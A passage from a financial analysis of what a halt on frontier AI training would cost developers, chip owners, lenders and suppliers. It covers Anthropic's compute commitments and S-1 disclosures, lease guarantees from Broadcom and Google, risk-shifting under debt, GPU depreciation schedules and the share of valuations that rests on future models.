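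Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is higher than the October list's, even though it counts fewer kinds of payment. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), it leaves out $150–175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments. These are probably the estimated TPU capacity and the AMD deal, which came to $145–170 billion in October. Without them, the October list comes to about $637 billion, about $258 billion less than the November total. Tom's Hardware noted that the prospectus mentioned deals it didn't describe. Long data center leases may account for much of the difference, since some of the agreements last 20 years.

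The table of obligations as of 30 September included $320 billion of the total. The other $575 billion consists of leases that hadn't started by then and contracts that Anthropic signed later.

Other published figures cover parts of the same commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing alone, and up to $750 billion with leased chips. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News) combines $417 billion of agreements with the TPU capacity for 2028–2031. The *Wall Street Journal* put cloud agreements at around $450 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

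None of these totals is discounted, although a dollar due in 2036 is a smaller burden than a dollar due now. If Anthropic paid the $900.9 billion evenly over ten years, the payments would be worth about $600 billion today at a discount rate of 8 percent.

### Reselling unused capacity

A company that halts alone would lose much less if it could rent its unused capacity to rivals, but it isn't clear that Anthropic can. The contract-by-contract account in Tom's Hardware lists minimum payments and exit terms but mentions no right to resell capacity or transfer a contract. Cloud providers generally don't let customers transfer agreements without their consent, and Amazon and Google would rather sell spare capacity themselves than compete with a customer who had bought it at a discount.

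The Broadcom leases may be more flexible, since Anthropic controls whole racks for five years. But the racks are collateral for the loans that paid for them, so the lenders would probably want some control over who used them. Subletting is common elsewhere in the business. For example, Anthropic rents some of its data center space from the cloud company Fluidstack, which rents it from the firms that build the sites.

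Anthropic can also sell the chips' output instead of the chips. Mint reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the company could move capacity to inference without changing any contract. It could put the capacity to use this way if customers wanted the extra output.

Even a contract with no exit clause can be renegotiated. If computing is scarce and another customer will pay more, the supplier gains by releasing the original customer, as long as they can agree on how to share the difference. This would probably work if Anthropic were the only developer to stop, but if every developer stopped, its suppliers would have no replacement customer and would hold it to its minimum purchase commitments.

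### Who loses when the tenant stops

The companies that own the equipment finance it in several ways. Five deals show where the loss goes when the customer halts a project.

#### CoreWeave's loans

The neocloud CoreWeave borrows against both its chips and its customers' contracts. In July 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a long-term contract with OpenAI. In such loans, a subsidiary holds the chips and the contract, draws the money as it installs equipment, and uses the customer's payments to cover interest and principal.

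If OpenAI halted a line of models, it would still owe CoreWeave the same payments under a take-or-pay contract, so the lenders would not be affected. OpenAI would bear the loss, minus whatever it earned from using the chips for something else. If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave's subsidiary would have to rent out the chips at the market price. CoreWeave's shareholders would lose first, and the lenders would lose if the new rent and the resale value of the chips didn't cover the debt. The customer contract is therefore worth more to a lender than the chips are, particularly if it lasts as long as the loan.

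#### Meta's Hyperion campus

In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to build Hyperion, a $27 billion data center campus in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent. The venture owns the buildings and their power and cooling. It borrowed most of the money, so the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Meta rents the whole campus under four-year leases with options to extend.

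A four-year lease is too short to repay the debt on a building that lasts for decades. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap:

payment = the smaller of the cap and (guaranteed value − market value)

If the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion, provided the cap was at least that high.

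If Meta halted one line of models, it would keep paying rent on the campus but would lose little because it could use the site for advertising and recommendation systems. If it left after four years, it would have to cover most of the fall in the site's value under the guarantee, so its right to leave is worth less than the short lease suggests. Any loss above the cap would go to the venture's owners and then to its bondholders. A halt on all frontier training would reduce the campus's market value when Meta was most likely to want to leave, and the guarantee would then cost it the most.

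#### Broadcom's and Google's guarantees

Anthropic has too short a record for many lenders to rely on its promise to pay, so its suppliers take on part of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two such arrangements.

In one of them, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company called AI XPV Platform, which buys more than a gigawatt of TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It releases the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the collateral. There are three groups of lenders:

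- the A1 group lent $6 billion at one percentage point above the yield on US government bonds;
- the A2 group lent $24 billion at 5.75 percent;
- the B group lent $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent and gets its money back only after the other two.

Broadcom makes the TPUs for Google and guarantees the A1 and A2 loans, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and would then cover what the A1 and A2 lenders were still owed.

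Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $23 billion outstanding, $20 billion of it in A1 and A2 and $3 billion in B. If the racks sold for $9 billion, all of it would go to the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom would pay them the other $11 billion, and the B lenders would lose their $3 billion unless they could recover some of it from Anthropic. If the racks sold for $21 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would lose $2 billion.

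The other arrangement covers five data centers that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for servers and $15.2 billion of debt. The debt comes to about $10.6 million per megawatt, roughly three quarters of the typical cost of a data center without its computing hardware. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, which pays the company that owns the site, and that company pays its lenders. If Fluidstack stopped paying, Google would cover part of the loss. At Lake Mariner in New York State, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum toward the debt.

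Since Epoch AI published its analysis in August, Broadcom has given a larger guarantee. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a $63 billion company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic doesn't meet its lease obligations, Broadcom will pay the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the price at which the equipment sells, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. With $50 billion outstanding, the guarantee works like this:

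| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 0 | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $16.25 billion | $13.75 billion |
| $5 billion | $31.25 billion | $13.75 billion |

The lenders bear the first losses, up to 27.5 percent of the outstanding amount, and Broadcom covers the rest up to about $43 billion. The lenders would therefore absorb the loss from a small fall in chip prices, while Broadcom would bear most of the loss if prices collapsed.

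These guarantees would not matter if Anthropic halted a project but kept paying its rent. If a halt covered the industry and Anthropic ran out of money, TPUs would be hard to sell, and Broadcom would be paying out on its guarantees while its chip sales were falling. Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA told *Fortune* that TPUs are riskier to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, said that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The guarantees also give Broadcom and Google a reason to oppose a halt, on top of the chip and cloud sales they would lose.

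| Deal | Tenant halts a project but keeps paying | Tenant leaves or stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's loan for OpenAI | OpenAI | CoreWeave's shareholders, then its lenders |
| Hyperion | Meta | Meta up to the cap, then the venture's owners, then bondholders |
| TPU leases, $34.5 billion | Anthropic | B lenders and Broadcom |
| TPU leases, $63 billion | Anthropic | Lenders up to 27.5 percent of the outstanding amount, then Broadcom |
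| Five data centers | Anthropic | Google for part of the loss, then the sites' owners and lenders |

### Debt payments per GPU-hour

A chip owner without a long-term customer has to repay its loan from market rents. Suppose a lender advances $30,000 per GPU on a new H100 server, about three quarters of the asking price given earlier, to be repaid in equal yearly payments. By the loan formula given earlier, the payment at 9 percent interest over five years is about $7,700 a year, or $0.88 for each hour of the year. Over three years, the payment is $1.35 an hour. The length of the loan matters much more than the interest rate. A five-year loan at 12 percent costs $0.95 an hour, while a three-year loan at 6 percent costs $1.28.

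The owner also has to pay for electricity, space and staff. The table shows how much would be left at several rents after debt payments and these running costs, if the running costs were $0.60 an hour and the chip was always rented.

| One-year contract rent per GPU-hour | Left over, five-year loan | Left over, three-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| $2.35 (March 2026) | $0.87 | $0.40 |
| $1.70 (October 2025) | $0.22 | −$0.25 |
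| $1.65 (halt on all frontier training, upper estimate) | $0.17 | −$0.30 |
| $0.71 (halt on all frontier training, lower estimate) | −$0.77 | −$1.24 |

The last two rows apply the earlier estimate that a halt on all frontier training would leave rents at 30–70 percent of their previous level. An owner with a five-year loan could pay its debts as long as rents stayed at or above 63 percent of the March figure. Owners with shorter loans who depended on the market were already in difficulty at the October 2025 price.

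Even at $0.71 an hour, renting out the chip earns more than switching it off, because running it costs $0.60 an hour. If the owner went bankrupt, its lenders or the chip's next buyer would have the same reason to keep it running. Debt would therefore affect who owned the chips after a halt more than how many stayed in use.

### When debt makes owners keep going

Debt can also affect the decision to halt. Suppose a company can continue a project that has equal chances of paying 120 or 0, or switch its equipment to safer work that will certainly pay 80. The company owes lenders 90, and if it can't repay them in full, its owners lose only what they have invested.

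| | Continue | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff in total | 60 | 80 |
| Lenders receive | 45 | 80 |
| Owners receive | 15 | 0 |

Switching is worth 80 in total and continuing is worth 60, but the owners prefer to continue. If the project succeeds, they keep 30 after paying the lenders, and if it fails, the lenders bear the loss. If the company switched, everything it earned would go to the lenders. Without the debt, the owners would switch.

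This can happen even when the company is solvent. If it owes D, with D no more than 80, the owners receive 80 − D by switching and expect 60 − D/2 by continuing, so they prefer to continue whenever D is above 40. With a debt of 60, the company could switch, pay its lenders in full and keep 20, but its owners would still rather gamble on continuing, which gives them an expected 30.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analyzed this conflict, now called risk-shifting or asset substitution. They pointed out that lenders anticipate it and charge higher interest or restrict what the company may do, so the owners pay for the problem in advance. The company and its lenders can also renegotiate once the choice arises. In the example, the lenders could accept 60 instead of 90 if the company switched. They would then expect to receive 15 more than if it continued, and the owners would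 get 20 instead of 15. Such a bargain is easier with one bank than with hundreds of bondholders. A guarantee also makes a bargain harder, because lenders whom Broadcom will repay have less reason to make concessions.

Jensen (1986) later made the opposite argument about debt in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. Managers like to run large companies, so they may spend spare cash on projects that lose money for shareholders. His main example was the oil industry, which kept exploring in the early 1980s when the returns no longer justified it. Debt forces managers to pay the cash to lenders, so they have to ask investors for more money to continue a poor project, and the investors can refuse.

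Jensen thought this worked best in companies with plenty of cash and few good investments, and mattered less in fast-growing ones with very profitable projects. Most AI developers are closer to the second type. A take-or-pay contract also lacks the effect he had in mind, because it buys the capacity a project needs, whereas a loan repayment takes away money that managers could have spent on the project. Once a company has to pay for the chips, training another model on them costs it little extra. The discipline would come later, when the company had to ask investors for money to sign the next contract.

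Purchase commitments can cause risk-shifting just as loans can, because the 90 in the example could be money owed to a cloud provider. The effect depends on how close a company is to being unable to pay, and Anthropic isn't close. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to UA.News, about twice what its contracts require it to pay in the following year. Anthropic also estimated that its share sale and a private placement would raise another $84.6 billion. thezvi reports that its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. On these figures, it wouldn't make sense for its owners to gamble at their lenders' expense, because they have too much to lose.

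That could change over a long halt. Anthropic's payments will rise as capacity arrives, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn explains. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, compared with commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

A halt that reduced Anthropic's revenue or slowed the delivery of new computing capacity could also make some of the funding it is counting on to pay suppliers more expensive or harder to get. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can cover lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes that convert into shares. According to UA.News, the interest rate is normally 9 percent but rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, and Broadcom may then be able to convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price. On the full $42 billion,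 the higher rate would cost another $1.7 billion a year. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in stages, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity.

Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than the owners in the example. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, and the interests of people its conduct affects. They could therefore lawfully switch even if continuing paid stockholders more, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount.

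## Depreciation schedules and write-downs

After a halt, a company that owns its chips may have to report a large loss on chips it sells at a fair price, or may report no loss on chips that have lost much of their value. The result depends partly on how quickly it has been depreciating them.

Companies don't count the price of a chip as an expense in the year they buy it. They spread it over the chip's useful life, the number of years they expect to use it, and call the yearly charge depreciation. Most use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

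yearly charge = (price − expected resale value) / useful life

Suppose a company pays $30,000 for a chip, expects it to be worth nothing at the end of its useful life, and sells it after two years for $12,000. The chip's recorded value is its price minus the depreciation charged so far. The last row of the table shows an accelerated method, which charges a third of the remaining value each year.

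| Schedule | Depreciation over two years | Recorded value | Result of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years, straight-line | $10,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 loss |
| Three years, straight-line | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 gain |
| Accelerated | $16,667 | $13,333 | $1,333 loss |

In every case, the company pays $30,000 for the chip and sells it for $12,000, so its net cost is $18,000. The schedule only determines how much of that cost is recorded as depreciation and how much as a loss on the sale. US accounting rules define depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation", as Usvyatsky explains in *Depreciation of GPUs* (2025).

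None of these results measures the cost of halting. If the chip would have earned $5,250 a year for another four years in the halted project, those earnings are worth about $17,000 today at a 9 percent discount rate. Selling the chip for $12,000 therefore costs the owner about $5,000, whichever depreciation schedule it uses.

### When a company has to report a loss

Under ASC 360, the US accounting standard for buildings and equipment, a company tests a chip's recorded value only when something suggests that it is too high, so a fall in the chip's market price doesn't always require a write-down. Reasons to test include a sharp fall in prices, a big change in how the company uses the equipment and, often, a halt.

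The accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal describes the impairment test in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026). The company adds up the cash it expects from using and disposing of the equipment, without discounting later payments. If the total is below the recorded value, it records an impairment, writing the equipment down to fair value, the price a buyer would pay. If the total is higher, it reports no impairment.

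The next table applies the test to the chip with a recorded value of $20,000. It uses the earlier running cost of $0.60 an hour and assumes that the chip is always rented, lasts four more years and is then worthless. The buyer discounts the earnings at 9 percent.

| Rent per hour after the halt | Cash over four years | Value to a buyer | Write-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.65 | $36,800 | $29,800 | None |
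| $1.18 | $20,300 | $16,500 | None |
| $1.16 | $19,600 | $15,900 | $4,100 |
| $0.71 | $3,900 | $3,100 | $16,900 |

The owner would report no impairment until rents fell to about half their March 2026 level of $2.35. At $1.18, the chip is worth $3,500 less than its recorded value, but the accounts don't show the loss. International rules require discounting the cash flows, so a company that follows them would report it.

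Companies usually apply the impairment test to a group of assets that earn money together. A cloud company that pools the chips from a halted project with thousands of others in a profitable business would probably report no write-down. A neocloud that bought a cluster for one customer might have to test that cluster alone. Under US rules, a company that keeps using the equipment can't reverse a write-down, even if the halt ends and prices recover.

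The accounting also depends on what the owner does with the chips. The table assumes the same recorded value of $20,000 and a market price of $12,000.

| Owner's choice | Treatment under US rules | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Move the chip to other paying work | Depreciation continues | None, if the expected cash covers the recorded value |
| Leave it idle for a time | Depreciation continues, at $5,000 a year | None, on the same condition |
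| Put it up for sale | The owner records it at the expected price minus selling costs and stops depreciating it | $8,000 plus selling costs |
| Retire it in a year | The owner spreads the remaining value over that year | None at once, but $20,000 of depreciation over the year |
| Scrap it now | The owner writes off the remaining value | $20,000 |

An owner who wants to avoid reporting a loss therefore has a reason to keep the chips, even idle ones, when selling them would bring in more money. Leasing them to another developer, as SpaceX does with Anthropic, brings in revenue without the loss that a sale might cause.

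In late 2024, Amazon decided to retire some equipment early and recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). That was less than 1 percent of the $113 billion that its servers and networking equipment had cost.

Unfinished sites could produce larger losses. Companies don't depreciate a data center until it is ready for use, as National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains, so everything spent on a half-built one is still on the books. Amazon (2026) reported $71.7 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, up from $46.6 billion a year earlier. If a halt led a company to cancel a site that nobody else wanted, it would have to write off most of the cost at once.

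An AI company that rents capacity through a cloud contract has no chips on its books to write down. But if it closes a project and permanently stops using capacity it still has to pay for, US rules generally require it to report the remaining cost as a loss when it stops. If it moves other work onto that capacity instead, it reports the payments as they come due. Owners can likewise avoid an immediate loss by finding another use for their chips.

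### Longer useful lives from 2020 to 2026

Large cloud companies have roughly doubled the useful lives they assign to their servers since 2020. That year, Alphabet and Microsoft depreciated servers over three years and Amazon over four, according to The Deep Dive's *Nvidia Answers Michael Burry's Claims With Detailed Accounting*. The table lists later changes, based on DSHR's Blog (2025) for Microsoft and Oracle, *The Useful Life Question* for Alphabet, and Hudson Labs' collections of company disclosures for Amazon (*Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*) and Meta (*Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*).

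| Company | Year | Change for servers | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2022 | 4 to 5 years | −$3.6 billion |
| Microsoft | 2022 | 4 to 6 years | Not given |
| Alphabet | 2023 | 4 to 6 years | −$3.9 billion |
| Amazon | 2024 | 5 to 6 years | −$3.2 billion |
| Oracle | 2024 | 5 to 6 years | Not given |
| Meta | 2025 | 5 to 5.5 years | −$2.9 billion |
| Amazon (some servers) | 2025 | 6 to 5 years | +$1.4 billion |

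In January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some servers, while Meta lengthened it. Amazon said that technology was developing faster, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". In 2022 it had cited improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs to justify a longer life.

The two companies can both be right, because US rules define useful life as the period over which a particular company expects to use its equipment. Meta can move old chips to its own advertising systems, while Amazon has to find cloud customers for them. Usvyatsky points out that many of the earlier extensions covered whole fleets of servers made up mostly of ordinary processors. She thinks the better criticism is that companies didn't reconsider their useful-life estimates as they bought more GPUs, and she expects those still using six years for GPUs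 to follow Amazon.

In 2026 Meta extended the useful life of some of its non-AI servers to seven years, according to Calcalist's *The AI spending surge has a catch* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in July Microsoft said it planned to extend the useful life of its data center buildings from 15 to 25 years. Microsoft later announced the change for offices as well, citing its operating history and expected use of the buildings, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*.

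Annual depreciation on a $10 billion building is $667 million over 15 years and $400 million over 25. After five years, the building's recorded value is $6.7 billion on the old 15-year schedule and $8 billion on the new 25-year one. If a halt then forced Microsoft to sell it for $7 billion, the company would record a gain of $0.3 billion under the old schedule and a loss of $1 billion under the new one.

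These estimates affect profits more each year. Calcalist reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta recorded $41.6 billion of depreciation in one quarter of 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier. It also cites forecasts that the yearly total will exceed $430 billion within five years.

### Michael Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the cloud companies of inflating their profits by understating depreciation. Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate* quotes his post, which calls this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that companies buying huge numbers of Nvidia chips, which have a product cycle of two to three years, should not be lengthening useful lives. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026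 to 2028.

The dispute over depreciation schedules is about when companies report the cost of their chips. A company that spends $120 billion on chips reports $20 billion of depreciation a year over six years, or $40 billion a year over three. On the longer schedule, it reports $20 billion less in each of the first three years and $20 billion more in each of the next three. While spending grows quickly, the lower charges on new chips outweigh the higher charges on old ones, so profits can look better for many years.

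When a company understates depreciation, it overstates the recorded value of its equipment by the same amount. If Burry is right, the cloud companies will be overstating the value of their equipment by about $176 billion at the end of 2028. A halt that forced them to sell or write down all that equipment would add that amount to their reported losses.

Nvidia responded in a memo to Wall Street analysts that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because the chips last that long in practice, and that A100s still run at high utilization, according to The American Bazaar. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, credited this to improvements in CUDA software, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt* reports. Burry stood by his analysis. In October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Berlin that GPUs could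 now last eight years or more, according to a Russian article, *Nvidia* (2026).

CoreWeave, which depreciates its GPUs over six years, says it can lease them out again years after buying them, according to Valens Research. Longport's *A belated slap in the face* quotes the company as saying in August 2026 that it had signed an attractively priced contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. CoreWeave's competitor Nebius depreciates its GPUs over four years, according to Wccftech's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Depreciates Its GPUs Over 6 Years*.

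Nvidia and CoreWeave benefit if investors believe that GPUs last a long time, but independent evidence also suggests that they do. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) found that Google retired its P100 chips after nine years and Microsoft its V100s after eight. Neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. Operators at a research computing center replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. These rates are based on only six replacements, and the H100 data cover less than five months.

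Zeoli also disputes the 9 percent yearly failure rate that David Bader gave. The number matches a count of interruptions during one of Meta's training runs, and most GPU memory errors need only a restart. An owner would therefore probably lose far fewer chips than that rate implies.

A working chip can still be a poor investment. Rajgopal distinguishes whether a company spreads a chip's cost sensibly over time from whether the chip earns enough to justify that cost. Evidence that A100s are in use answers neither question. The price of the CoreWeave contract would be more informative, but it also reflects a shortage.

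Cooper isn't persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable. A company that sets them too long will eventually have to report higher depreciation or a loss when it retires equipment early, as Amazon did. Deducting a realistic resale value would also narrow the gap between schedules. A company that planned to sell the $30,000 chip for $12,000 after two years would record $9,000 of depreciation a year and report no loss if it got that price.

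The evidence for a useful life of five or six years is stronger than the evidence for charging the same amount each year. GPUs earn the most when they are new, and Zeoli finds that no large cloud company's schedule reflects this. US rules allow accelerated depreciation, but these companies generally use the straight-line method. Recorded values are therefore most likely to be too high in the middle of a chip's life, even if the company correctly predicts when it will retire the chip.

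### Do recorded values change decisions?

Recorded values shouldn't affect whether an owner keeps or sells a chip, since they change neither V nor A. Tax can be an exception, but companies calculate taxable income on separate schedules. Several studies suggest that managers consider recorded values anyway.

*The effect of firms' depreciation method choice on managers' capital investment decisions* (Jackson, 2008) reports experiments in which managers below executive level chose whether to keep or replace an old asset. The managers knew that replacing it would produce more cash. But replacement reduced reported earnings more under straight-line depreciation than under accelerated depreciation, because the old asset had a higher book value. Managers with the straight-line figures were less likely to replace the asset. They felt that the company had not yet had its money's worth from it, and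 this made them expect more from keeping it.

*The effect of depreciation method choice on asset selling prices* (Jackson, Rodgers and Tuttle, 2010) reports experiments in which managers sold used assets for less when the company had used accelerated depreciation than when it had used the straight-line method. The assets were identical, and the difference persisted when the managers knew the assets' fair value.

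*Economic consequences of firms' depreciation method choice* (Jackson, Liu and Cecchini, 2009) found the same pattern in data from real companies. Those using accelerated depreciation invested significantly more than those using the straight-line method, and companies that switched to straight-line invested less afterward. The cause is less certain here because companies choose their own method, and a company whose growth is slowing may both switch to straight-line and invest less.

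*Investment, Accounting, and the Salience of the Corporate Income Tax* (Edgerton, 2012) avoids part of this problem by comparing two kinds of tax incentive. An investment tax credit raises reported profit. Accelerated depreciation for tax purposes lets a company pay tax later but leaves reported profit unchanged. Edgerton found that the credits had a larger effect on investment, which suggests that companies care about reported profit as well as cash.

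The findings on selling prices apply best to a halt on all frontier training. An owner whose books show $20,000 for a chip may refuse $12,000 and hold out for more while the chip loses value. The longer useful lives that cloud companies have adopted since 2020 raise recorded values and probably make this mistake more likely. After a halt, owners could be slow to accept lower prices, and chips would take longer to reach buyers who could use them.

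The studies provide less evidence on whether a company would halt. The managers in Jackson's study gave up cash to avoid a lower reported profit, but a company that moves its chips to other paying work usually has no loss to avoid. If the halt required it to sell or scrap equipment, continuing would often be more profitable anyway. The recorded value would then only add to the owner's reluctance to halt, though it could change the decision if V and A were close.

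Executives deciding the future of a multibillion-dollar project also get more advice than a manager choosing between two machines. Cooper notes that companies may leave losses on disposals out of the adjusted profits they present to investors, which would make executives less afraid of reporting them. But Edgerton's results come from companies making real investments, so large sums and professional advice don't seem to remove the effect entirely.

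The size of the loss relative to the company's profits matters too. Selling 100,000 chips at a loss of $8,000 each would cut a company's reported profit by $800 million. Amazon's cloud business earned $14.2 billion in operating income in the first quarter of 2026, so an $800 million loss would be unlikely to decide whether Amazon halted a project. A neocloud has much less profit to absorb such a loss, which could also put the company in breach of any loan terms tied to its reported earnings.

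## Investor expectations

A company can keep every chip busy after a halt, report no write-down and still lose most of its market value. Its share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, and a fast-growing AI developer would earn most of those profits from models that don't exist yet. Those models raise V, the value of continuing, but not A, the value of the equipment in other work, so selling or leasing the equipment can't replace the lost profits.

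### The part of a share price that depends on future models

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, start from the standard way to value a company, which is to estimate the cash it will produce each year and count later years for less:

value = C₁ / (1 + r) + C₂ / (1 + r)² + C₃ / (1 + r)³ + …

C₁ is the cash the company produces in the first year and r is the yearly discount rate. If the company produces the same amount every year forever, the present value of that cash is C₁ / r. If the amount shrinks by a share d each year, the present value is C₁ / (r + d).

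Suppose an AI company's existing models earn 20 a year and the discount rate is 10 percent. Those models are worth 200. Investors pay 1,000 for the company because they expect future models to add 800 in value after training costs. If the company stopped training, it could move its chips to other work that earns 10 a year until they wear out in five years. That income is worth 38 today.

| | Existing models | Redeployed chips | Future models | Total |
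|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 200 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Every developer stops for good | 200 | 38 | 0 | 238 |
| The company stops alone for good | 67 | 38 | 0 | 105 |
| Every developer stops for one year | 200 | 9 | 727 | 936 |

The third row assumes that income from existing models shrinks by 20 percent a year as customers switch to better models from rivals.

In the second row, the company loses 76 percent of its value even though all its chips are in use, and it would lose 80 percent if they sat idle. The length of the halt matters far more than whether the chips are used. A one-year halt reduces the company's value by 6 percent, because the income from future models arrives a year late, and a two-week halt would reduce it by about 0.3 percent. Those two figures assume that all developers stop together and later resume where they left off.

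Anthropic's listing gives a rough idea of how much of an AI company's value can depend on expected growth. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and other holders can still claim, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, $68 billion a year forever is worth $680 billion, so growth would account for more than half the valuation even if Anthropic had no costs. With a 30 percent profit margin, it would account for about 86 percent.

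Some of that growth doesn't need new models. Anthropic has had more demand than it can serve, and companies that don't yet use Claude could start with the current version. But existing models lose value quickly. The price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, according to Morningstar figures in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A halt on all frontier training would slow this fall, since new models cause much of it. But prices would keep falling if developers of openly available models could keep training until they caught up, and Epoch AI puts them only about four months behind on average.

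A lower share price would also make it harder for a company to pay for chips it has already ordered. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $100 billion by selling new shares that make up 6 percent of the company after the sale. If its value fell by 76 percent, the new shares would have to make up 22 percent to raise the same sum.

Expectations matter less to the largest suppliers of AI equipment because, Wang and Chen argue, their valuations are better supported by revenue they already earn. But a chipmaker earns its revenue by selling new chips, and reuse of old ones would reduce those sales. A halt to training would therefore cost Nvidia more if AI chips were easier to reuse. Suppose developers own 100 chips, use half of them for training and need 20 more each year for inference. If they all stopped training, the 50 idle chips would cover the growth in inference for two and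 a half years, and developers would have no reason to buy new ones until then.

### What Anthropic told investors before its listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning its models would do more and more of the research that produces the next models. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

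In the first amendment, Anthropic said its estimates indicated that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Rijo quotes the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it would bring extra safety rules into force. The October prospectus warned that models built this way could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Automated research would be an obvious target for a government halt, so investors were paying for growth that depends partly on work that might be stopped.

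thezvi concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic warns in its filing that its existing safety measures could already make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

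Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made that promise and at $965 billion in May 2026. A pause costs shareholders more when they expect more growth, so the higher valuation may have influenced the decision. The timing alone can't establish this, because competition also increased over those years.

Another newsletter, itbb, points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus on 1 June and three days later argued publicly that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier development. The two actions are compatible if Anthropic means a pause that also binds its rivals. In the example above, a one-year halt by all companies costs shareholders 6 percent, while a company that stopped alone could permanently lose its customers.

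Anthropic also told investors that more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old and that each new version had increased sales, according to TechCentral.ie. It warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". The 80 percent figure overstates how much revenue Anthropic would lose in an industry-wide halt, since customers usually move to new models and many would have kept using the old one if there had been nothing better. It is better evidence of what Anthropic could lose if it stopped and its rivals didn't.

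Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. A warning that something could happen is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. The revenue figure is more informative because it is a statement of fact. Thezvi also thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic is more likely to stop than its investors assume, and its shares would fall further if it did.

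Anthropic might have another reason not to stop alone. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the company tells investors that AI has to become more capable to become safer. A company that believes this would see a halt as a loss for safety as well as revenue, although the belief is also convenient for a company that sells AI models.

### Founders' votes and the public-benefit duty

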